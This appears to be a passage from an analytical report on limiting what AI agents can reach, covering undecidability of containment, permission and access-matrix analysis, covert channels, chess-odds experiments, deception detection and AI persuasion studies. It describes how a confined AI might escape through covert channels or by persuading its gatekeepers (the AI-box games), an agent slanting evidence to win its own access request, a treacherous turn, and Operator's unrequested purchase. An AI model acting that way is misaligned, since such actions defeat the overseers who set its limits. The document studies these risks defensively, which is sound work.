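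A checker for arbitrary programs must therefore sometimes be wrong, sometimes fail to finish, or reject every program it can't show to be safe. A cautious firm could accept the third option, which blocks all the dangerous programs but also some harmless ones.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, make the same argument about harm to people. They imagine a procedure that takes any program and its input and decides whether running the program will harm anyone. They then build a program that first runs another program, T, sealed off from the world so that T can't hurt anybody, and does something harmful only if T stops. A procedure that could decide whether the whole program does harm could therefore decide whether any T stops, which is impossible because the halting problem is undecidable.

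To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can run any program and that it has at least one operation that harms people. They conclude that no procedure can block it in every case where it would do harm and allow it in every other case. At best, they write, people could make the error rate very small but never zero.

The assumption that a program can perform some harmful operation matters most for a limited system. If none of the operations available to programs on a machine can hurt anyone, then no program on that machine harms people, and a checker that always outputs "harmless" is correct. Rice's theorem doesn't apply, because it requires that some programs have the property in question, which here is harming people. Somebody still has to establish that the operations are harmless, which is difficult when one of them is writing to people.

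### Checking one particular program

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. This program's behaviour is easy to predict, even though no procedure can predict the behaviour of every program. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem, even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Engineers have also proved that much more complex programs, such as an operating system, do what their specifications require.

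Alfonseca and colleagues knew about such proofs but argue that the methods work only for very restricted programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change can't be so restricted. CSER answers that even an AI better than people at all their routine tasks wouldn't need to run arbitrary programs, so its designers could build it not to. This is a fair reply to the theorem, but it doesn't help much with coding agents, whose job is to write and run new programs.

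A time limit helps more. If the surrounding software kills any program after a million steps, it is decidable whether the program will use a harmful operation, because someone can run a copy in isolation on the same input for that many steps and watch.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) similarly proposes building AI from models that always halt, so that people can decide whether they are aligned. It adds that a model that always halts may still be misaligned. Halting makes it possible to decide whether a model is aligned on a finite list of inputs, but may not be enough if the number of possible inputs is unlimited. Consider a program that takes a number *n*, runs another program T for *n* steps, and does harm if and only if T has stopped by then. This program always halts, but finding out whether any *n* leads to harm means solving the halting problem for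 T. A language model that accepts text only up to a certain length does have a finite list of inputs, but the list is too long for anyone to work through.

Finite memory has much the same effect as a time limit. A machine with *n* bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states. If it receives no input and makes no random choices, each state determines the next. Within 2ⁿ steps it must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat the same cycle forever, so watching it for that long reveals everything it will ever do. With input, more than one state can follow a given state, but a search through at most 2ⁿ states must still end. Every real computer has finite memory, so its behaviour is decidable in principle.

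This helps little in practice, because the number of possible states doubles with each added bit of memory. Ten bits allow 1,024 states, which a laptop can check immediately. Three hundred bits allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For 8 gigabytes of memory, the number of states has more than 20 billion digits. The count must also include any other storage the program can write to and read from, so an agent that can save notes on an outside server has more memory than its own machine provides.

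Even tiny programs can be hard to check. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of the busy beaver, the machine that writes the most symbols before stopping among machines with the same number of internal states. These machines have unlimited memory, so the counting argument doesn't apply to them. The five-state record holder ran for 47,176,870 steps, and when they wrote, nobody had proved whether about 40 other five-state machines would ever stop. An online collaboration settled those cases in 2024, but no algorithm can determine for every machine whether it will stop.

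People can often avoid the enormous search by proving something about all the states at once. Suppose the payment software keeps a running total for the day, starting at 0, and accepts a charge only if the new total would be 500 dollars or less. The total starts within the limit, and no accepted charge can take it over, so it stays within the limit all day. This proof covers every possible series of charges, whichever agent makes them.

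Verifying the software that enforces a limit is therefore much more promising than verifying the agent. That software is usually smaller, and the staff can state its requirements exactly, such as "never execute a delete command". Nobody has an equally exact definition of a misleading letter. The proof about the payment software still depends on the machine running the code as written and on every charge going through that software.

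In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed theorems of this sort and concluded that those about the limits of deduction rule out guarantees of 100 per cent security. That is right for guarantees that must cover arbitrary programs, or a whole system including its hardware and users. But it can be possible to prove a narrower claim, such as that a particular payment program, run as written, never accepts more than 500 dollars in a day. Brcic and Yampolskiy also found that some impossibility theorems are too specific, or rest on unstated assumptions that limit where they apply.

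### Rights that a program can acquire

A firm can write down all of a program's permissions, which makes them look easier to check than its behaviour, but the program may be able to change them or get a program with other permissions to act for it. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked in *Protection in Operating Systems* whether one could tell in advance that a program would never acquire a right it wasn't meant to have.

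Their model is a table called an *access matrix*. It has a row for each program or user, a column for each thing they might use, and a list of rights in each cell. A set of commands changes the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present and then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys rows and columns. For example, one command might let the owner of a file give anyone else the right to read it.

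Suppose the firm now also lets the office agent read the payroll file, so that it can answer questions about pay, and lets it write to the newsletter folder. Every Friday, a separate program sends everything in that folder to all customers.

| | Payroll file | Newsletter folder |
|---|---|---|
| Office agent | read | write |
| Mailing program | none | read |

Each of the agent's two permissions, reading the payroll file and writing newsletters in the folder, is harmless alone. With both, it can copy the salaries into the folder, and the mailing program will send them to every customer. The staff can add this to the model as a command: if one program can read a file and write in a folder, and a second program can read the folder, then give the second program the right to read the file. Running the command once puts "read" in the empty cell.

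Someone can find this by applying the command, but not by approving the table cell by cell. They don't have to guess why an agent would send salaries to customers, which it might do by mistake. Under the principle of least privilege, the firm would then remove whichever of the two permissions it can more easily do without.

Anyone can do this by hand for two programs and two objects, but Harrison and colleagues proved that no procedure can do it for every access matrix and every set of commands. Their proof uses the matrix to simulate a computer. A chain of rows represents the computer's memory, the rights in the cells record its contents, and the commands imitate the computer's steps. One particular right appears in a new cell only if the computer reaches its final state, so anyone who could always predict whether that right would appear could solve a version of the halting problem. They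 also showed that the question can be undecidable even for a single fixed set of commands.

The question becomes decidable under some restrictions, such as limiting every command to a single change to the table. Harrison and colleagues thought this restriction unrealistic, since such a command can't both create a file and record who owns it. Tripunitara and Li later found that the proof for this case wrongly treated deletions as irrelevant. Their paper, *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, repairs the proof and confirms the result. It also shows that the general question stays undecidable under several other definitions of what it means for a right to leak.

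Another restriction prevents commands from creating new rows or columns, which is closer to an office with a fixed set of accounts. The question is then decidable but can still be very slow to answer. With 5 programs, 10 objects and 3 kinds of right, the table has 150 yes-or-no entries and about 1.4 × 10⁴⁵ possible states.

The staff can get a cautious answer much faster by pretending that nobody ever loses a right. They start with the present table, add every right that some command could grant, and repeat until nothing new appears, which takes at most 150 additions. This method can produce false alarms, because a program might have to give up one right to get another. But it won't miss a right that a program could acquire, since the commands in this model check only that rights are present. The staff must have listed every command for this to hold, and leaving out the copying command would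 have hidden the payroll problem.

### Permissions that combine across agents

Firms increasingly run several agents that read each other's work. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that least privilege isn't enough for these agents, because it means examining each agent's permissions separately. He proposes asking what an agent could cause together with all the agents it can influence.

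In Parisel's model, the firm's resources form a tree, with the whole company at the top, then divisions, departments and so on. The distance between two actions on different resources is *F* × 2^−(2*D*+1), where *D* is the depth in the tree of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and *F* is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with the resources' sensitivity. Two actions on the same resource have distance zero. In his example, Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, one level below the top. For sensitive resources in these departments *F* is 1.75, so the distance is 1.75 × 2⁻³, or about 0.22. With the same *F*, actions on two resources that share only the company as a whole are 0.875 apart.

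One agent can influence another if it can write something that the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. In the model, an arrow connects them if the actions involved are also far enough apart to meet a threshold the firm chooses. An agent's "effective autonomy" includes its own actions and those of every agent it can reach by following arrows. Parisel requires that no agent's effective autonomy span more than a chosen distance, that the firm have approved every arrow, and that no pair of agents form one of three dangerous combinations.

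In Parisel's example of one such combination, one agent writes evidence into a review queue and requests access to a release. A second agent reads the evidence and decides whether to grant the access. Both agents stay well within their individual limits, but the first can influence the decision about its own request through the evidence it writes, so the model flags the pair.

The example also shows how much the result depends on the threshold. The model flags the pair only because the deciding agent can also read a deployment policy in Engineering, which has nothing to do with the manipulation. Without that permission, the largest distance between the two agents' relevant actions would be about 0.05, below the threshold of about 0.22. The model then wouldn't flag the pair, although the first agent could slant the evidence just as easily.

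Parisel lists other limits. The model ignores time, the order of actions and conditional approvals, so it may overestimate or underestimate the risk. It gives reading a file and deleting it the same location, so the distance between them is zero. Its sensitivity labels cover secrecy and integrity but not lost money, physical safety or service availability. It also depends on the firm describing its resources and approval rules correctly. A flag means that somebody should review the arrangement, but it doesn't prove that a working route to harm exists. Parisel tested the model only on an invented company.

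These simplifications make the check fast. For 10 agents with 20 actions each, a computer can find the distances by comparing at most 36,000 pairs of actions. The calculation doesn't depend on how capable the agents are.

Other researchers also regard combined permissions as a weak point. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources and named two main unsolved problems. One is enforcing permissions at the moment an agent uses a tool, and the other is limiting what its permitted actions can do in combination.

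### Credentials that nobody issued

A credential is a password, key or token that lets a program use a service. If nobody has issued a credential for the payroll system, no agent can misuse one, however clever the agent is. OpenAI's Operator, for example, couldn't have made its unrequested purchase without a means of payment.

This guarantee covers only that credential, though. The agent might reach the payroll system through a different account, or through a program that has access and acts on requests without checking who is entitled to make them. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem. The agent might also persuade an employee to fetch the data, or exploit a bug. The staff therefore have to know what other routes exist, and the access matrix is one way to look for them.

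Withholding credentials also hampers an agent that needs them for its work. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of issuing permissions separately for each task. The test used 600 written tasks for six departments of an invented company. Each task was labelled with the permissions it required, out of a possible 15. Noyan weighted the riskiest permissions 3, the middle group 2 and the least risky 1, so an agent with all 15 scored 31.

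The design has three layers. The first limits each department to a fixed set of permissions. The second is a small language model that reads each task and predicts the permissions required for it. The third bans certain combinations of permissions, such as reading a database and contacting outside websites, except in departments whose work requires both. Noyan trained the model on 500 tasks and tested the system on the other 100.

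| Layers in use | Share of the weighted permissions removed | Test tasks left without a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Department limits | 27.9% | 2 of 100 |
| Classifier | 84.2% | 21 of 100 |
| Department limits and classifier | 84.4% | 23 of 100 |
| All three | 84.4% | 23 of 100 |

Limits set by task removed about three times as much as limits set by department. But the score counts every permission removed, including the necessary ones, so a system that granted nothing would score 100 per cent, and the last column is just as important. Before the experiment, Noyan had decided that a usable system should leave fewer than 10 per cent of tasks short and reach a precision of at least 0.90, meaning that roughly nine in ten of the permissions it grants are necessary. No version met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger commercial model, left only 11 tasks short in the main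 comparison, but its precision was 0.84.

The first two layers left an average score of 4.85 per task, of which only about 0.53 came from permissions that the task didn't need. Most of the remaining danger therefore lies in necessary permissions, such as the ability to email customers when that is the agent's job, and a misbehaving agent can still misuse these.

Banning certain combinations of permissions added nothing because the classifier never granted a banned combination. Without the classifier, the bans reduced three departments' permissions by 11.5 to 13.6 per cent, but also blocked between 6 and 31 per cent of their legitimate tasks. This was nearly always because the department held both permissions in a banned pair although the task needed only one. Noyan suggests, but didn't test, enforcing the bans while the agent works, so that they would apply only when it tries to use both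 permissions.

The classifier has 355 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and took about fourteen minutes to train. Noyan argues that it can supervise far more capable agents because it judges the task, which doesn't get harder to read as the agent gets more capable. This is a good answer to the worry that only an equally capable system could set the limits. The argument fails if an attacker or the agent itself can write the task description, since the classifier will grant whatever permissions a misleading description seems to require. All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the results don't show how often the classifier would be misled.

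### Counting what a system can output

A firm can also limit what the agent may output. If the agent may send only three bits, it has 2³ = 8 possible outputs, and each could be the number of a letter that the staff have written. The staff can read all eight letters beforehand, and the agent can't send a ninth, so this part of its work is no longer a rich domain. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a stricter proposal, which would let a confined superintelligence answer only yes or no.

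Ordinary text has far too many possible forms for this kind of inspection. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 100,000⁴⁰⁰ = (10⁵)⁴⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible replies of 400 tokens, and specifying one of them takes about 6,600 bits. A computer that had examined a billion replies a second since the Big Bang would have examined fewer than 10²⁷ by now. Most of the possible replies are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to read.

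Even with only eight letters, the staff can't tell from reading them whether the agent will choose the right one. A letter confirming an order is harmless to a customer who placed one but expensive if it goes to someone who didn't. So the staff have to consider the worst letter the agent could send in each situation. If even the worst letter would never cost the firm more than 200 dollars, the harm from one letter is capped at 200 dollars, whichever letter the agent chooses.

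Repetition weakens the limit. An agent that chooses one of eight letters every day for 30 days can produce 8³⁰ sequences, or about 10²⁷. The staff can no longer examine every sequence, but they can still multiply the cap by 30 to show that the letters will cost at most 6,000 dollars. Multiplying works if the costs simply add up, but it doesn't work for information, because short messages can together reveal something that none of them would reveal alone.

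All these counts assume that the agent affects the world only through the outputs that the staff have counted. The computer scientist Butler Lampson explained why this is hard to guarantee. His paper *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) asked how to run a program so that it can't pass information to anyone except whoever called it. He distinguished three kinds of channel through which information might leak. *Storage channels* are places where the program can write and somebody else can read. *Legitimate channels* are outputs that the program is supposed to produce. *Covert channels* use features of the computer that nobody intended for communication.

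To seal the program off completely, its owner has to find and block every channel. Lampson thought the number of channels was "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", but he doubted that anyone could rigorously identify all of them in a system of even moderate complexity. Staff who rely on counting outputs therefore still have to list the ways the computer lets information out.

Lampson offered a less demanding alternative for people who can tolerate some leakage, which is to limit how much information the covert channels can carry. If engineers can hold the channels to a total of one bit an hour, at most 24 bits escape in a day, whatever the program sends. At that rate, a program would need about nine months to pass on as much information as a single 400-token reply can hold. But 24 bits are enough to pick out one name from a list of 16 million, and the total doesn't include any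 channel that the engineers haven't found.

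## Experiments with chess engines that start with fewer pieces

A firm that withholds tools from a stronger system still has to judge what the system can do with the tools it still has. Chess players have long measured something similar by giving odds, where the stronger player sometimes agrees to start without a knight, a rook or the queen. Engines now beat every human at ordinary chess, so when an engine gives a human odds, the more capable player has fewer resources. Both players see the whole board, and the rules prevent them from using anything outside it.

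Elo ratings make the results comparable. A player rated *D* points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)) per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A player 400 points behind should score about 9 per cent of the available points. On the scale used by FIDE, the international chess federation, a typical international master has about 2400 points, and grandmasters usually have more than 2500.

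### An amateur against Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal tried to find out how many pieces Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, would have to start without before an amateur could beat it. titotal's rating was equivalent to about 1100 on the FIDE scale, and Stockfish 14's was about 3549. With equal pieces, the Elo formula predicts that titotal would score one point in about 1.3 million games.

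| Pieces Stockfish started without | Games titotal describes | Share titotal won |
|---|---|---|
| One rook | About 50 | About 2% |
| Two bishops | 4 | About 50% |
| Queen | 10 | About 90% |

Four games are too few to estimate a win rate precisely, but the difference in results between rook odds and queen odds is far too large to be luck. titotal won by avoiding obvious blunders and exchanging pieces at every opportunity. Players usually count a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, and a bishop or knight as 3. By that count, titotal began the queen-odds games with 39 points against 30, or 30 per cent more. Once both sides had exchanged all their bishops and knights, the lead was 27 to 18, or 50 per cent, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with.

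The rook was much less help because it starts in a corner and usually does little until late in the game. By the time titotal could use the extra rook, Stockfish had often won back most of the difference. Extra pieces also help less when a player doesn't know how to use them. titotal quotes an estimate that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old.

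titotal was answering the claim that nobody can expect to beat a superior opponent, so there is no point in discussing the details of a fight with a smarter AI. The queen-odds games refute this as a general rule. titotal concluded that some imbalance of resources will always be too great for intelligence to overcome, while admitting that the games say very little about how large it would have to be outside chess.

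### Engines built to give odds

Stockfish is designed to choose the move that works best against the best reply. This is sensible when the sides are equal, but a player without a queen loses against the best replies whatever they do, so this method does little to favor moves that set traps. Critics of the experiment pointed this out and added that strong humans do better. The grandmaster Aman Hambleton gave away his queen for a pawn in the first few moves of every game in a series on chess.com and still reached a rating of about 2100. titotal had also suspected that a grandmaster might do better than the engine by choosing traps that a particular opponent would miss.

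Volunteers have trained versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, to play with particular handicaps. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster, runs these "odds bots" on his home computers. Kaufman and another developer explain in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the training games set a network with missing pieces against a second network that imitates human play. The two never swap sides, so the engine learns which moves people are likely to miss. Each network needed between 100,000 and 500,000 such games.

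Changing how the engine looks ahead brought another large gain. Leela builds a tree of possible moves and replies, adding one position at a time. Normally, it spends more and more of its search on the opponent's strongest replies. The longer it searches, the more it plans for a perfect opponent and the worse it gets at tricking a fallible one. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, fixed this by freezing the proportions in which the search tries the opponent's replies after a set number of visits. For example, if the limit is ten visits and the search has by then tried a good reply seven times and a blunder three times, it keeps trying the blunder three times in ten, however bad a deeper search shows it to be. The engine still searches its own moves in full.

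Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against the same opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Games won with the usual search | Games won with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

The usual search method limited how much extra computing power could help an engine without a queen, and one independent researcher removed that limit. Somebody who had tested only the usual search would have wrongly concluded that the limit applied to any method. Inability arguments can fail in the same way, because a system that fails a task in testing may succeed once someone finds a better way to use it.

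Leela Chess Zero's early post *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* gave the queen-odds bot a rapid rating of about 1800 on Lichess, a free chess website. In March 2025, shortly after the project adopted Joshi's search, Kaufman estimated that a player needed a Lichess blitz rating of about 2550 to break even with the bot in games of five minutes per player plus three seconds a move. People play better in rapid games, which allow more time, so not all of this rise reflects improvement in the bot. titotal's Lichess blitz rating was 1200. If the rating formula held over so large a gap, which is doubtful, titotal would now score about one point in 2,400 games at a handicap where titotal had once won 90 per cent of the time.

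Results against much stronger players followed:

| Opponent | Pieces the bot gave up | Time for each player | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | Knight | Blitz | Bot won 14–2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | Rook | 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | Bot won 9.5–4.5 |
| Club players and masters in Jerusalem, November 2025 | Rook | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | Bot won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |
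| Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | Queen, in return for a knight | 3 minutes plus 1 second a move | Xiong won 20–14 |

The Jerusalem games are the best evidence because the players had hours to think, prize money to play for and little chance to cheat. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, the rook-odds players had an average FIDE rating of 2166. The bot scored 22 out of 31 against them, which by the Elo formula puts it about 155 rating points above their average, at 2321. It played up to 12 games at once, at blitz speed, on a single graphics card. Many of the players were aged 12 to 23 and probably stronger than their ratings, so 2321 may be slightly too low.

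No human won with an accuracy below 97 per cent, measured by comparing each move with Stockfish's choices. Some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent. Winners score high partly by definition, since a player who keeps a winning position to the end has made few serious errors. But the results still show how few mistakes a player with an extra rook could make and still win.

*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes the public challenge that Xiong won, which had a 300-dollar prize. To win, a titled player with a Lichess blitz rating above 2500 had to outscore the bot over 30 consecutive games. At three minutes a game with no added time, the bot scored over 86 per cent against the strong players who tried, so Kaufman added a second per move. Masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 games, and only Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating was above 2700, finished ahead.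 The runner-up, Felix Xie, lost 32–25. The bot had no network trained for this handicap, so it used one made for rook odds.

### How well experts predicted the results

Everyone who forecast these games knew exactly which pieces the engine had, yet experts repeatedly underestimated what it could do with them. Few people who judge an AI agent will ever know its reach so completely. Kaufman recalled in March 2025 that, ten years earlier, the best engine was about level with ordinary grandmasters in blitz when it started without a knight. Some people might have imagined that engines would one day start without a rook, but they would have thought starting without a queen was a joke. Later bots have since played strong masters after starting without a queen.

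Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, made a similar mistake after already losing the knight-odds match. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that he expected the extra rook to make more of a difference than it did and was surprised to lose by five points.

Some forecasts overestimated the engines. One reader of titotal's post had put the chance of beating Stockfish at queen odds at 1 per cent, but titotal won nine games out of ten. When the bot gave up two knights in Jerusalem, it did worse than its blitz results had suggested, although the Leela Chess Zero project counts only five such games and thinks three of the opponents were underrated.

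Forecasts based on the bots' recent games were fairly accurate until somebody improved the bots, whereas forecasts based on general knowledge of chess had been poor. In March 2025, Kaufman guessed that perhaps the top 50 blitz players could win a match against the queen-for-knight bot. A year later, with less time on the clock, a player of about that strength won and several other grandmasters failed. A firm could likewise learn more about its agent from supervised trials than from thinking about what the agent is permitted to do, but it would have to repeat the trials after every upgrade.

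Experts always knew that the worst possible outcome was the human losing a game, but they misjudged how often that would happen. Removing the engine's queen makes a loss less likely but still possible, and how much less likely depends on how good the engine is. Leaving the engine only its king rules out a loss however good the engine is, because a lone king can't give checkmate. A spending cap also holds regardless of how capable the AI system is.

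### Time and simple positions

Human players did much better with more time. Leela Chess Zero compared the Jerusalem games with 59 blitz games that the same rook-odds bot had played against members of the world's top 50. The bot performed at 2909 in blitz and 2321 in Jerusalem, a difference of about 600 points. By the Elo formula, a player who scores 3 per cent against the bot in blitz could expect to score 50 per cent with 90 minutes on the clock. The difference is approximate because the two groups of opponents were very different, but Kaufman considers it larger than the usual gap of about 500 points between human play at the two speeds.

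Much of a handicapped engine's apparent strength therefore depends on its opponent having little time to think. In *Queen for Knight challenge*, the chess programmer Christopher Whittington (2026) objected that the challenge was almost meaningless because people make obvious mistakes in blitz, and he asked for games of half an hour or more. Kaufman replied that strong players are hard to recruit for long games with small prizes, and that readers can assume the bot's rating is several hundred points lower at slow speeds. This correction is reasonable for estimating the bot's rating, but the blitz results matter in their own right for assessing a danger, since people don't always get 90 minutes to respond.

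The people who won usually did so by simplifying the position, as titotal had done. All five winners in Jerusalem got through the complications into endgames they could win. The bot won by keeping the board so complicated that people eventually missed something, although masters given enough time can usually see the tactics involved. Simplifying is harder against the odds bots because they avoid exchanges. Kaufman explains that they do this because a player who is behind by 8 points to 9 is better off than one who is behind by 4 to 5.

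In the queen-for-knight games, the bot often headed for a closed position, in which the pawns block each other and the human can hardly make progress without giving back material. People who broke through needed more than 70 moves on average to win. Participants found it fairly easy to draw, because the bot usually allowed a repetition of moves while it was far behind. But one amateur rated 2082 on Lichess, who blocked the position at rook odds and shuffled his king back and forth, drew five of his 14 blitz games and lost nine.

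A chess player's opponent can decline an exchange of pieces, but a firm can remove its agent's permissions without the agent's cooperation if the surrounding software enforces the removal. The firm can therefore keep the agent's work simple enough to follow, for example by limiting it to one folder and one kind of payment.

### Noticing a deception without understanding it

Chess players know that their opponent is trying to beat them, but in other games a player may not realise that their opponent is more sophisticated and is misleading them. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) used computer simulations to study whether such a player can still protect themselves.

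In one of their games, a sender receives one unit of money in each of 12 rounds and offers part of it to a receiver. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way, and if it refuses, neither gets anything. The receiver knows of only two sorts of sender, those that choose offers at random and those that want to keep a certain share but will raise their offers if refused. Refusing a random sender is pointless, so the receiver accepts whatever such a sender offers.

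A sender that can simulate the receiver's reasoning takes advantage of this:

1. It opens with a fairly generous offer, which the self-interested senders that the receiver knows about would hardly ever make.
2. The receiver concludes that the sender is random.
3. The sender cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is equally likely to make any offer, so low ones don't change the receiver's mind, and it goes on accepting them.

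The receiver can't work out what is happening because its model doesn't include senders that reason about the receiver's beliefs. Alon and colleagues therefore gave it two checks that don't require it to understand the trick. The first uses an ordinary file-compression program, which shrinks repetitive sequences more than varied ones, to compare the pattern of offers with 200 simulated sequences from each known type of sender. The second compares the receiver's total earnings with what each known type would have produced. If no known type passes both checks, the receiver refuses all further offers, and both sides earn nothing from then on.

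The receiver's threat to walk away changes the sender's behaviour in advance, because a sender that can simulate the receiver can predict when it will leave. The sender still pretends to be random, but it has to vary its offers and keep the receiver's earnings plausible. In one setting, this reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40 per cent.

The protection was imperfect and sometimes reduced the receiver's earnings. Against a sender content with a small share, the best settings raised the receiver's earnings from 0.1 to about 0.2 a round. Against a greedier sender, most settings ended the relationship so early that the receiver earned less than if it had let itself be cheated, although the sender lost a great deal too. Against a truly random sender, even the most tolerant settings cut the receiver's earnings from about 0.5 to 0.4 a round, and the strictest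 raised a false alarm almost every time. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that a sender might imitate ordinary behaviour well enough to escape detection.

A second game shows how a player can limit its losses without knowing what the other player is planning. Each round, one player picks a row and the other picks a column, and the column player pays the row player the amount shown. If the amount is negative, the row player pays instead.

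| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |

The row player knows that this table is in force, but the column player thinks it might be another table, in which the column player would lose nothing by picking left and 4 by picking middle. A crafty row player bluffs by choosing bottom, the natural choice under the other table. A naive column player then picks left and loses 4. But a column player that reasons one step further recognizes the bluff, picks right and gains 2 every round. The row player can't conceive of such an opponent, so it attributes its losses to chance and keeps choosing bottom.

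With the pattern check added, the row player detects that these choices don't fit any column player it knows. It switches to top, the row with the best worst case, where it can't lose anything whatever the column player does. The column player's best answer is middle, and both end with nothing. The row player needed to know only its own possible payoffs to find this option.

Staff who can't follow their office agent's reasoning could use similar checks. They might compare the prices it negotiates and the complaints it causes with those from earlier years, and withdraw its access if something looks wrong. This would stop an agent that was making honest mistakes as well as a deceptive one. But the simulated receiver could be cheated for a few rounds and still recover, whereas a firm might lose everything in the first. A spending limit helps by reducing how much the firm can lose in each round,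 so staff have time to notice a pattern before the losses become serious. The simulated receiver also started with an accurate description of every ordinary type of sender, which a firm with a new kind of agent would not have.

### How far chess resembles the real world

Critics of titotal's comparison have mostly objected that the rules of chess are closed and completely known, so a losing player can't invent a new piece or recruit one of the opponent's. titotal agrees that secret information, new technology and betrayal would all tend to favour the more intelligent side. But chess does have one legal way to recover a lost resource. An engine that starts without a queen may still get one by moving a pawn across the board. Human players know this rule and can guard against it, but staff who remove an agent's permission have no complete list of the ways it might get that permission back.

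Turn-taking also protects the human, because even a fast engine must wait for a reply after each move. Critics point out that outside chess, a fast system could take a thousand actions in the time a person needs for one. A firm can restore something like turns by requiring a person to approve each action, but it would then lose much of the benefit of using an agent.

Chess players can also see the whole board and know when the game has started. One reader of titotal's post raised a version of Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which people never get to use their larger resources because the AI hides the conflict until it has won. This objection applies more strongly to plans to fight an AI that has already turned on people than to limits that a firm sets before it switches an agent on, because those limits don't depend on detecting hostility.

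Other differences make chess harder for people than the real situation would be. A firm can usually stop its agent, but a chess player can't switch the engine off. The human players also had to think unaided, whereas a firm can use other software to check its agent's work. The organisers in Jerusalem guarded against cheating because a player with an extra rook and their own chess engine would have had a huge advantage. And the odds bots' developers trained them to find human weaknesses, while most office agents aren't trying to defeat their owners.

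Practice may be the hardest advantage to reproduce. Xiong said that playing many one-minute games against the queen-odds bots had helped him win the challenge. By December 2025, people had played more than a million games against the odds bots, and losing did them little harm. A firm can rehearse with fake payments and copies of its data, but it can't practise on real customers without harming some of them.

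Chess also leaves out persuasion. The engine can't talk to its opponent, so it can win only by moving its own pieces.

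## Experiments on what a system limited to text can do through its readers

Suppose the firm takes away its office agent's mailbox and money, so that it can only write answers for staff to read. A manager who reads an answer can still sign a contract or pass on a password, so the agent can still act through any reader it persuades. This is the hardest case for limits on reach, because an agent with no readers would be useless. Staff also can't check every possible form of ordinary text in advance, and proponents of the argument about smarter agents regard human psychology as an especially rich domain.

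Yudkowsky made an early attempt to test this in 2002. He played a confined AI in two role-playing games, and both times persuaded a human "gatekeeper" to let it out. *AI-box experiment* quotes him as saying that he later played three more games for money, winning one and losing two. Five games is a small sample, and the players kept the transcripts secret, so nobody else can check what worked.

### How far a conversation moves opinion

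In the largest experiment since then, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025). In each chat, which lasted nine minutes on average, the model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

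The average set-up moved opinion by 9.4 points more than the control. A month after talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, participants still showed between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect. Hackenburg and colleagues also measured what made the models more persuasive:

| Change to the model or its instructions | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power used in training | 1.6 |
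| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the reply it expects to persuade best (open-source models only) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

Personalization increased persuasion much less than many people had feared. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Picking the best reply had a much larger effect. It raised the persuasive effect of a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o. Withholding the largest models from people therefore wouldn't keep persuasive AI away from them.

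The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and these were often wrong. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The falsehoods don't seem to explain the persuasion, since telling one model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of everything they tried would move opinion by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

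### AI against paid human persuaders

These figures are hard to judge without knowing how well a person would do. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled earlier comparisons and found that AI and humans were, on average, practically equally persuasive. The results varied with the model, the topic and whether there was a real conversation. Experiments with newer models and better-motivated humans have mostly found the AI more persuasive.

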